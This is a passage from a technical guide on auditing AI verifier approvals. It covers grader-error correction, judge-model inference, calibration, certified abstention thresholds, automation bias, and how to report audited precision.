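| 6 to 10 | 15% | 25 | 17% to 35% |

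To get the overall precision, the developer weights each group by its share of approvals:

0.40 × 87% + 0.45 × 71% + 0.15 × 25% = about 71%

Simply pooling the 300 grades would give 61%, because late approvals make up a third of the sample but only 15% of what the system delivers.

In this case, stratifying barely narrows the interval for the overall figure, but it gives a usable estimate for the late approvals. An ordinary random sample of 300 would include only about 45 of them.

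The developer should choose the groups before seeing any grades. With enough ways of dividing the sample, some group will look unusually good or bad by chance.

### Correcting for the graders' mistakes

Let g be the probability that a grader passes a correct output, and h the probability that a grader passes a wrong one. Both come from the controls. If the true precision is P, the share of outputs that graders pass is gP + h(1 − P). Solving for P gives

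P = (share passed − h) / (g − h)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have long used to correct disease rates for test errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, but it works for human graders too.

In the audit where experts passed 88 of 100 outputs, precision is 0.68/0.76, or 89%, if the controls show that experts pass 96% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If they pass 98% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, precision is 0.48/0.58, or 83%. The 12 reported errors can therefore mean that about 11 or about 17 outputs in 100 are wrong.

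The correction increases the margin of error because g and h are also estimates. With 50 controls of each kind in the 89% case, the margin grows from about 6 percentage points to 11. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find which kind of control would reduce it more. Here, known-good controls would, because most approved outputs are correct, and the best mix is about four known-good controls to each known-bad one.

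METR's adjustment is the same formula with g = 68% and h = 0. It assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. METR couldn't test this assumption because it had no known-bad patches as controls. If maintainers accepted 10% of the patches they should reject, the adjusted share of passing patches worth merging would fall from 55% to 47%.

The correction becomes unreliable when g − h is small. A grader that passes every output gives a pass rate of 100% however many are correct, and no formula can recover the precision from that. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against applying g and h measured on one generator's outputs to another's. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, g − h was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's error rates for both could reverse the result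 and produce an interval that clearly favoured the less accurate model.

Controls should therefore resemble the outputs under audit and ideally come from the same generator. Human-written controls may not be similar enough, since graders might treat a model's style differently. If error rates differ between easy and hard outputs, a method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can allow for a different rate in each group.

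### Combining expert grades with a judge model's

A judge model can grade thousands of approved outputs for little money, and experts can grade a few hundred to measure its bias. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). With 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the basic estimate is

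precision = judge's average on the large sample + average of (expert grade − judge's grade) on the small sample

Suppose that experts and a judge both grade 200 randomly chosen approved outputs.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find correct | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Experts find wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Experts find 85% of the sampled outputs correct and the judge finds 81%, so the judge's average is four points too low. If the judge passes 83% of another 5,000 approved outputs, adding those four points gives an estimate of 87% correct.

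In this example the judge makes the estimate worse. The margin of error is 5.6 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the 200 expert grades alone, because the judge disagrees with the experts too often. A refined method, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

precision = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the small sample)

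The interval here is narrowest when λ is about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 86% with a margin of 4.5 points. Expert grading alone would need about 245 outputs to match that margin, so the 5,000 judge verdicts have replaced only 45 expert grades.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can save. They consider unbiased methods that combine a random sample of expert labels with yes-or-no verdicts from a judge. However many verdicts the judge gives, these methods can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

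1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.19 and the limit is 1.24.

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. Such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. It makes mistakes at least as often as the model does, so measuring its bias takes nearly as much work as measuring the model's accuracy.

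In an audit, the precision of the approvals takes the place of the evaluated model's accuracy, and it is often high. If 90% of approved outputs are correct, a judge has to agree with experts on more than 90% of them before it can cut the work by more than half. High agreement alone isn't enough, because a judge that passes every output would agree with the experts 90% of the time and add no information. The system's own verifier is such a judge if the developer uses only its accept-or-reject verdict, because it has accepted every output in the sample.

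Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on real data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor was below two, and often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but the factor still stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

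These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the limit is mathematical, so it also applies to newer judges. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. Suppose 90% of approved outputs are correct, and a judge catches 90% of the wrong ones while failing one in 90 of the correct ones. Each expert grade is then worth almost five grades used without the judge. Judges can be much less accurate on matters of taste. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers.

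PPI and the Rogan–Gladen correction can both use a judge's grades, and researchers disagree about which is better. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI's estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen's in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains unbiased when the expert-labelled outputs have a different mix of correct and wrong answers from the rest, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. In an audit, the experts label a random sample of the same approved outputs, so the mix differs only by chance and PPI is the better choice.

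PPI loses that advantage if experts label only the outputs on which the judge seemed unsure. The basic formula then gives a biased estimate, and the developer needs a version designed for selective labelling. Small expert samples can also make the intervals too narrow. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used PPI with labels for 5% of the items in three benchmarks, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time.

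## Turn the audit into a confidence figure or an acceptance threshold

If an audit records the verifier's score next to each expert grade, a developer can use it to calculate a separate confidence for each score, or to set a minimum score below which the system abstains. Both require more grades than calculating a single overall precision.

### One figure for all approvals

The simplest result to publish is the audited precision with its exact interval, such as "88% of approved outputs are correct (95% interval 80% to 94%, 100 outputs graded)". The interval helps readers avoid comparing figures when the samples are too small to show a difference. Saldivar and Slivinski also tested Theoria on questions from GPQA Diamond, where 97.1% of its certified answers were correct, against 91.4% on the first set. But the 97.1% is based on only 34 answers, one of them wrong, so its 95% interval runs from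 85.1% to 99.5%. A second error would have lowered the figure to 94.1%.

The estimate is the best forecast of whether the next approval will be correct, but someone who has to promise a minimum precision should quote the lower limit.

A sample with no errors doesn't justify 100% confidence. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write proofs of 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, and three GPT-5.5 calls judged each proof by majority vote. One member of the team reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, which puts the 95% lower limit on precision at 74%. To estimate the probability that another accepted proof is correct, a developer can use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary correct output and one imaginary wrong one to the sample and gives 11/12, or 92%. The rule treats every value of precision as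 equally likely before the audit, so a developer who has results from earlier audits can do better by starting from those.

### A confidence for each score

Suppose experts grade 400 delivered patches, divided by critic score into four bands of 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, every patch in a band has the same score.

| Critic's score | Correct, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 70 |
| 0.86 | 80 |
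| 0.95 | 78 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the share correct against the score, with one point per band. If the critic is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. All four points lie below it, so the critic is overconfident. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 9.5 percentage points, and the gap in the top band is 17.

*Recalibration* replaces each score with a confidence based on the audit. The developer could use the share correct in each band, but that would give a patch scoring 0.95 slightly less confidence than one scoring 0.86. With 100 patches in each band, the 95% intervals are 69% to 86% and 71% to 87% respectively, so the difference may well be chance. Isotonic regression merges neighbouring bands until confidence never falls as the score rises, giving both bands a confidence of 79%.

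Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

This needs fewer grades because there is less to estimate. But neither method can represent a critic that gives its highest scores mostly to polished wrong patches, as in the earlier example where only 20% of the patches in the top band were correct. The developer should look at the raw bands before fitting anything.

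The *Brier score* measures whether the resulting confidences are useful. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

| Confidence given to each patch | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The critic's raw score | 0.209 |
| 70%, the overall precision | 0.210 |
| The recalibrated score | 0.198 |

The raw scores are hardly better than giving every patch 70%. Recalibration helps only a little, because this critic isn't very good at separating correct patches from wrong ones. The Brier score of 0.198 is also optimistic, because the same 400 grades were used to set the confidences and to test them. A fair test would fit the confidences on some of the grades and calculate the Brier score on the rest.

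The comparison with a constant confidence matters because calibration error and Brier score both look good when nearly all outcomes are the same. In the best single run without feedback that Yang and colleagues report, the judges accepted 27 of 398 proofs (6.8%). A critic that predicted a 7% chance of acceptance for every proof in that run would have had a calibration error of 0.2 percentage points and a Brier score of 0.063, but it would not have helped identify the 27 accepted proofs.

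The same thing happens when nearly all outputs are correct. If precision is 95%, giving every approval a confidence of 95% produces a Brier score of 0.048. A critic with a Brier score of 0.05 on those approvals would be worse than using that constant 95%.

### Fit the confidences on delivered outputs

A score can mean something different for the candidate that the system delivers than for the rest, so fitting the curve on all the candidates can give the wrong confidence for delivered answers, even though it provides many grades per request instead of one. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard problems, with ten tries allowed, a developer who fitted confidence on all accepted candidates would assign 87% confidence to delivered answers that are correct 71% of the time. The optimizer's curse has a similar effect when the system delivers the top-scoring candidate instead.

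The solution is to run the complete system on a sample of requests, with its usual number of candidates and tests or tournament, and fit the curve to the outputs it delivers. The fit can also include the attempt number, since outputs approved on late attempts in the mixed example were much less reliable than those approved on early ones.

In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how selection affects a verifier's confidence in the answers it picks. They generated the answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. One verifier, a "probe", was a small network that read the model's internal state at the end of each answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. On MATH problems, increasing the number of candidates from four to 64 raised the accuracy of the probe's chosen answers from 72.0% to 74.3%, but its confidence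 in them became less reliable, with a Brier score 27% worse.

Their own verifier assesses all the candidates together, using the generator's internal states for each answer and the share of candidates that agree with it. It can therefore learn to score a confident-looking answer lower when the other candidates don't support it. With this verifier, the Brier score on MATH winners stayed about the same between four and 64 candidates, and at 64 it was 22% lower than the probe's. Accuracy also improved on problems from two school mathematics competitions, from 49.0% to 51.0% on AIME and from 52.7% to 58.7% on AMC12.

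Kim and colleagues trained this verifier on all candidates and didn't refit it on winners. Across their five test sets, the average gap between its confidence in the winners and their accuracy was 7 to 17 percentage points. Some of that gap is due to chance. The largest gap came from the smallest set, which had 134 problems. If those were spread evenly over the ten score bins, even a perfectly calibrated verifier would show a gap of about 10 points. Still, a developer couldn't safely quote the verifier's confidence without checking it on delivered answers. The method also requires the generator's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.

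### What abstention gains and costs

Once each score has an audited confidence, the developer can withhold outputs below a minimum score. This usually raises precision but leaves more requests unanswered. The table shows the results of applying several minimum scores to the 400 patches. Its last two columns give the average value per request on the scale used by Stroebl and colleagues, where a correct approval is worth 1, a wrong one −C and an abstention 0.

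| Minimum score | Acceptance rate | Precision | Value if C = 1 | Value if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 76% | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 79% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 78% | 0.14 | 0.03 |

If C = 1, the system should deliver every approved patch, because even those in the lowest band are correct slightly more than half the time. If C = 3, a patch is worth delivering only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct, so the minimum should be 0.8. If C = 5, the requirement is 83%, which no band meets, so the system shouldn't deliver any patch without further checks.

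Counting an abstention as 0 assumes that it has no downside. If a person then has to write the patch, the developer should score the abstention below 0 to account for that work, which makes a lower minimum more attractive.

The developer uses the same grades to choose the minimum score and to measure its precision, so the score that looks best may do so partly by chance. A certified threshold accounts for this.

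### Selective thresholds

Here, a certificate is a statistical statement that outputs scoring above a threshold have an error rate no higher than some limit. (When Saldivar and Slivinski call an answer "certified", they mean only that it passed Theoria's judges.) The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable error rate, and δ, the permitted failure rate, or how often the procedure may certify a threshold whose true error rate is above α. For "at most 10% error at 90% confidence", both are 10%.

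*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) traces this kind of certificate to work on selective classification by El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). With a single threshold, the certificate works as follows.

1. The developer fixes the threshold before seeing any grades.
2. Experts grade a random sample of delivered outputs, and the developer sets aside those that score above the threshold.
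3. The developer calculates an exact upper limit on the error rate of those outputs, using a method whose limit is too low at most δ of the time.
4. If the limit is α or less, the developer certifies the threshold. Otherwise there is no certificate, and the system abstains on every request.

If the audit finds no errors, the limit follows the earlier formula for a run of passed tests, with δ in place of 5%. For δ = 10%, the limit first falls to 10% or less after 22 correct outputs.

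If the developer tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes, the simplest correction is again to divide δ by the number tried, which allows each threshold a failure rate of 0.5%. The minimum sample size for a certificate then rises from 22 to 51.

| Errors found above the threshold | Grades needed, one threshold | Grades needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 51 |
| 1 | 38 | 72 |
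| 2 | 52 | 90 |

These counts include only outputs above the threshold. If half of all deliveries score that high, the developer has to grade about twice as many.

The minimum of 22 outputs is also rarely enough. Suppose the true error rate above the threshold is 5%, half the limit. The chance that 22 outputs in a row are all correct is 0.95^22, or 32%, so a threshold that meets the requirement would still fail about two times in three. Balaji calculates that earning the certificate with 20 thresholds takes about 195 graded outputs above the threshold if 5% of them are wrong.

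Correcting for several thresholds raises the upper limit on the error rate less when the sample is larger. Among the 400 patches, 200 score above 0.8 and 42 of those are wrong. With δ = 10%, the upper limit is about 25% if the developer fixed that threshold in advance and 27% if it was one of four.

The developer can also test several thresholds, each at the full δ, by listing them in a fixed order from strict to lenient and stopping at the first failure. The procedure then certifies the last threshold that passed. It can certify a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. However, the strictest thresholds may have too few graded outputs above them to pass even without errors, which ends the test immediately. Balaji therefore starts further down the list, where the sample should be large enough. The developer has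 to choose both the list and the starting point without using the grades that will test them.

### Conformal selection

Conformal selection, which Balaji credits to Jin and Candès (2023), accepts part of a batch of new outputs instead of certifying a permanent threshold. It compares each new output with outputs that were graded wrong.

Suppose the audit found 99 wrong outputs, and the system has a batch of 100 new outputs. For each new output, the developer calculates a p-value by counting how many of the 99 wrong outputs scored at least as high, adding one, and dividing by 100 (99 plus one). If three scored at least as high, the p-value is 4%, which means that few wrong outputs get such a high score.

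The developer then sorts the new outputs from the smallest p-value to the largest and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. With m outputs in the batch, the rule finds the largest r for which

r-th smallest p-value ≤ α × r/m

and accepts the first r outputs. Suppose α is 10% and the 40th smallest p-value is 4%. Since 10% × 40/100 is also 4%, the rule accepts those 40 outputs, unless a longer list qualifies too. Even if all 100 new outputs were wrong, only about four of them should score this high, and four errors among 40 accepted outputs is 10%.

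Conformal selection gives a different guarantee from a selective threshold. Over many repetitions with new grades and new batches, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong averages at most α. A batch with no accepted outputs counts as zero in this average. The share in any particular batch can exceed α.

The number of wrong outputs in the audit limits how selective the rule can be. With 25 wrong outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or 3.8%, so at α = 10% the rule must accept either at least 38.5% of a batch or none of it. Lowering that minimum share to 10% takes 99 wrong outputs, which means grading about 990 deliveries if 10% of them are wrong. Better systems make fewer errors, so finding enough of them takes more grading, and their developers usually also want a lower α.

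### When the guarantees apply

Both methods assume that the graded outputs and the future ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them all wouldn't change the probability of what the developer observes. In practice, the graded outputs have to come from the same system, mix of requests and selection process as the future ones. Taking ten candidates from each request breaks this assumption, as does grading only the requests that users complained about. The exact limit for a selective threshold requires the slightly stronger assumption that the outputs are independent draws from one source.

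Balaji tested whether thresholds still work when the requests change, by setting them on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, and applying them to the same models' answers on other benchmarks, including science and commonsense questions. In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score, the model's overall error rate on the new benchmark was above the certified limit, and in 40 of those the error rate among accepted answers was above it too. In the other 27, where the new questions were easier, the error rate among accepted answers never exceeded the limit. The error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the rate among all answers, so the thresholds no longer reduced errors by much.

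Even with exchangeability, the guarantee holds on average across requests, not for each kind of request. A certified error rate of 10% could come from 2% on easy requests and 40% on hard ones.

### Certificates that rarely issue

The main experiment in Balaji's October 2026 preprint tests how useful these certificates are when a developer has only a modest number of grades. It paired seven open models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, with three main scores each, for 21 pairs. One score came from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and the other two came from its internal states. Each model had 67 to 158 GSM8K problems for setting the threshold, and Balaji repeated the procedure 1,000 times with different random splits of the problems.

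The permitted failure rate was 10%. Balaji set the error limit α at three-quarters of each model's usual error rate, because accepting everything could meet a limit at or above that rate. For a model that was wrong 16% of the time, α was 12%.

With the standard method and up to 20 thresholds, 15 of the 21 pairs received a certificate in at most 10% of repetitions. The average acceptance rate was 5%, counting repetitions without a certificate as zero. The best pair received a certificate in 62% of repetitions and accepted 39% of answers on average. When α was 5% for every model, every score accepted less than 0.1% of answers.

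Conformal selection did no better. Even with α equal to the model's usual error rate, it accepted nothing in 74% of repetitions on average. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the sample contained only six or seven wrong answers, too few for the method to accept anything.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order raised the average acceptance rate from 5% to 16% and the average issue rate, the share of repetitions that produced a certificate, from 10% to 28%.

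These models are small, and current systems make few mistakes on school arithmetic. The scores were also trained on little data, with as few as four wrong answers for the most accurate model. Better verifiers would therefore probably receive certificates more often. But the minimum sample sizes follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any system.

### Why an issued certificate can be wrong

A low issue rate also weakens the certificates that do appear. The procedure can fail only when it issues a certificate, so

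P(certificate wrong | issued) ≤ δ / P(issued)

With δ = 10% and an issue rate of 50%, up to 20% of issued certificates can be wrong. If the issue rate is 10% or lower, the formula allows all of them to be wrong.

Balaji gives the extreme example of a procedure that ignores the grades, certifies the whole output at random 10% of the time, and otherwise abstains. If the system's error rate is above α, every certificate the procedure issues is wrong. Yet it fails only 10% of the time overall, so it meets the definition of a valid procedure.

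A standard method can stay within its permitted failure rate even when most of the certificates it issues are wrong. Balaji simulated a verifier with known error rates and 78 graded problems, where 22% of answers were wrong and α was 11%. The standard method issued a certificate in 0.4% of 20,000 simulated samples, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Its overall failure rate was about 0.25%, far below the permitted 10%. In another simulation, with a better verifier, 154 problems and a less demanding limit, the method issued a certificate 56% of the time, and only 0.3% of the certificates were wrong.

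For half of the wrong certificates in the first simulation, the true error rate exceeded the limit by no more than 11% of its value, or about 12% instead of 11%. An excess this small may be tolerable for a coding assistant but not where the limit is a safety requirement.

A developer can't tell from one certificate how often the procedure would have issued one. Balaji recommends estimating the issue rate by simulation before anyone grades the sample, using the verifier's AUC and the system's usual error rate. These forecasts were off by 10 percentage points on average, but ranked the 21 pairs fairly well.

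The simulations also give a rough idea of how many grades to collect. For a system that is wrong 16% of the time and a limit of 12%, a verifier with an AUC of 0.76 gets a certificate in most samples of about 200 problems, and accepts half of the answers with about 500. With an AUC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems aren't enough to accept half. Spending money on a better verifier is then likely to help more than spending it on further grading.

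### Certified thresholds after best-of-32

Selection causes the same problem for certificates as for recalibrated scores. Balaji set thresholds on single answers from two models with about 4 billion parameters each, then applied them to the top-scoring answer out of 32. The table shows the error rate among accepted answers, as a multiple of the limit, when the procedure issued a certificate. The last column shows the average acceptance rate when Balaji instead set the threshold on best-of-32 answers.

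| Model and score | One answer | Best of 32 | Accepted after calibrating on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 22.2% |

In three of the four cases, selection pushed the error rate above the limit, by 12% to 52% of the limit's value. For Qwen3-4B with the probe, about 15% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with a limit of 10%. The 15% figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 45 of 1,000 repetitions, all using the same 243 problems. An overall failure count would have hidden the problem. Most repetitions issued no certificate, so the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in at most 5.6% of all repetitions.

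Setting the threshold on winners makes the guarantee valid again, since the graded answers then go through the same selection as the delivered ones. But in those three cases the system accepted almost nothing. The fourth did better because choosing among 32 answers had reduced that model's error rate to 12%, already below its limit of 16%. Calibrating on winners therefore can't make up for a score that doesn't separate correct winners from wrong ones.

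### Choosing among the three

The choice depends mainly on how many delivered outputs experts can grade and how much harm a wrong approval does.

| Outputs graded | Wrong approvals are easy to undo | Wrong approvals are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Plain estimate with its interval | Plain estimate, and a person checks each approval |
| A few hundred or more | Recalibrated score | Certified threshold, if the expected issue rate is high |

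With fewer than 100 grades, each score band contains too few to tell the bands apart, and the audit will probably never produce a certificate. The plain estimate at least uses all the grades to calculate a single number.

A recalibrated score is most useful when mistakes do more harm to some users than to others. One developer can accept a patch at 60% because tests on a private copy will catch any damage, while another waits for 90% before changing a payment system. The score is worth using only if it beats a constant confidence on grades that weren't used to fit it. Otherwise, the constant is just as good and easier to explain.

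A certified threshold makes sense when one rule applies to everyone and somebody needs a stated limit on errors, for example in a contract. The developer should choose one threshold in advance if possible, publish the certificate along with how often the procedure issues one, and decide beforehand what to do if it doesn't. Lowering the standard after a failed attempt would invalidate the guarantee.

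Stricter error limits require much larger audits. At 90% confidence and with one threshold, certifying an error rate of at most 5% requires checking 45 accepted outputs and finding no errors, and certifying at most 1% requires 230. If the system will deliver only 200 outputs in its lifetime, having an expert check them all takes less work than certifying the 1% limit.

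## Report an approval and recheck it when the system changes

An audited confidence figure is useful only if readers see it and it still describes the system they are using. Without that figure, they can judge an approval only by its label, and experiments suggest that people often give such signals too much weight.

### Why people trust approvals too much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It produces two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A developer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as merging a faulty patch because it passed, and an error of omission by overlooking a security hole because the verifier didn't flag it.

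Reading a label takes a second, but checking a patch may take an hour, and effort affects what people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Knowing about AI's weaknesses isn't enough to prevent the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those randomly assigned to receive advice with serious planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

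Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer with its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the AI's answer contradicted a physician's correct one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

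The citations were informative. The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. The physicians relied on a good signal even in the cases where it was misleading. (These groups weren't randomly assigned, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder.)

Over-reliance isn't universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which adopting a wrong AI prediction caused harm in only 12 of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those observations, so about one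 in ten of its mistakes led to harm.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. Their behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, and developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex. A smaller experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), found that fuller explanations raised trust in an AI reviewer, but trust didn't correlate with following its advice. A team that wants to know whether its users over-rely on approvals should therefore record how often they accept wrong ones, rather than ask how much they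 trust the system.

Most of these experiments tested AI advice, not a label such as "all tests passed", so the size of the label's own effect is uncertain. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied a closer case, a university course that gave students AI-written materials labelled as checked by an expert. The students relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves, and trusted it because they knew the tutor who had done the checking. *Verified, not generated* warns that a label can stay in place after the checking has become cursory or a model update has changed the output. It proposes recording what was checked, who checked it and when.

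### What to publish with an approval

A selection-based system needs a slightly longer record.

| Item | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The claim checked | Taking "passed the tests" to mean "does what I need" |
| Generator and verifier versions | Applying the figure to a different system |
| Number of attempts allowed, and the one that passed | Trusting a tenth attempt as much as a first |
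| Acceptance rate | Assuming that the system answers every request |
| Audited precision, with its interval and sample size | Taking approval as proof |
| Known gaps | Skipping checks that the verifier never made |

Suppose an audit found 88 of 100 approved patches correct. With invented details for the rest, the statement could read:

> Experts graded 100 randomly chosen patches from those approved in September 2026 and found 88 correct (95% interval 80% to 94%). A patch counts as correct if it fixes the reported problem and existing features still work. The system used generator 4.1, test suite 12 and critic 2.3 with a minimum score of 0.7. It made up to five attempts per request and delivered a patch for 70% of requests. The tests do not cover the mobile app, and the experts did not assess security. The 88% figure applies only to these versions, these settings and similar requests.

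The alternative, "all outputs passed verification", is true of every system that delivers only what its verifier accepts, including one whose outputs are mostly wrong. A team that receives 200 patches might take it to mean that none are faulty. From the audited statement, the team can instead expect about 24 faulty patches, with a plausible range of 13 to 40. They can also calculate that if they merge ten patches whose faults are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 28% (0.88^10).

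The attempt number should appear beside each patch, since it varies between patches. If the audit graded late approvals separately, the label on a late approval should give that group's figure instead of the overall 88%.

### Whether stating uncertainty helps

Ideally, a statement of uncertainty leads people to reject more wrong outputs while still accepting correct ones. If it only makes them warier, they will reject more correct outputs too.

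Several studies found that communicating uncertainty had little effect beyond changing users' confidence or willingness to accept answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers lowered users' confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing the uncertainty in a forecast made people less confident in their decisions, but their confidence was unrelated to their performance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect of uncertainty explanations on confidence or self-reported reliance.

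The format can also have unexpected effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

| Uncertainty shown for | Effect compared with showing none |
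|---|---|
| The whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Each reasoning step | Less confidence, and less checking of outside sources |
| Each word | More agreement with the AI |

None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. However, the model produced the uncertainty figures, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers for which those figures were good. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people see a model's own uncertainty estimates, which may be poorly calibrated, so an audited figure could work better.

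Other results are more encouraging. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lead people to rely less on wrong suggestions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that people make better decisions when they see an interval alongside a single estimate, which is a reason to publish both.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most relevant positive result, from a randomized trial with 72 physicians. The physicians evaluated six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored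 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

The trial tested the overall figure and the individual ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped. The individual ratings probably mattered more, because an overall figure gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another. If 88% of patches are correct and a developer rejects a fifth of them at random, they can still expect 12% of the rest to be wrong. Scores, attempt numbers and known gaps help the developer decide which patches to check.

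The overall precision helps a developer decide whether to review an approved patch at all. Suppose a wrong patch wastes five hours of a developer's time, and a review that would catch it takes 20 minutes. At 88% precision, a developer who skips the review loses 36 minutes on average, so the review is worth doing. A developer who believes precision is 99% expects to lose only three minutes and will skip it.

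### Changes that void the figure

An audit describes one system and one mix of requests. Suppose a system makes one attempt at each request, and half of the requests are easy. Its candidates are correct for 90% of the easy requests and 20% of the others. With t = 90% and f = 15%, precision is 88%. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

| Change | Example | New precision |
|---|---|---|
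| New generator | Its mistakes are more convincing, so f rises to 30% | 79% |
| Harder tasks | Hard requests go from half to four-fifths of the total | 76% |
| Lower score threshold | t rises to 95% and f to 25% | 82% |
| More attempts | The limit goes from one to ten | 79% |

Even when a change raises precision, as a stricter threshold often does, the old figure is still wrong. The first row is a particular risk when the generator is upgraded, because f tends to rise as the generator gets stronger. Changing the verifier, the prompts or the test suite also makes the old figure invalid. So does training the generator on its own approved outputs, which can make its errors harder to notice.

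### Training on approved outputs

Developers often want more training data, so they keep the outputs that pass a verifier and train the next version of the generator on them. Some of those outputs are wrong, but training still teaches the new generator to imitate them. It may then make the same mistakes more often, and the verifier will accept them again.

Suppose a system makes one attempt at each of 1,000 requests and gets 600 right. The verifier always rejects 300 of the 400 wrong answers and always accepts the other 100. Each round of training halves the number of errors the verifier rejects and increases the number it accepts by a quarter.

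| Rounds of training | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
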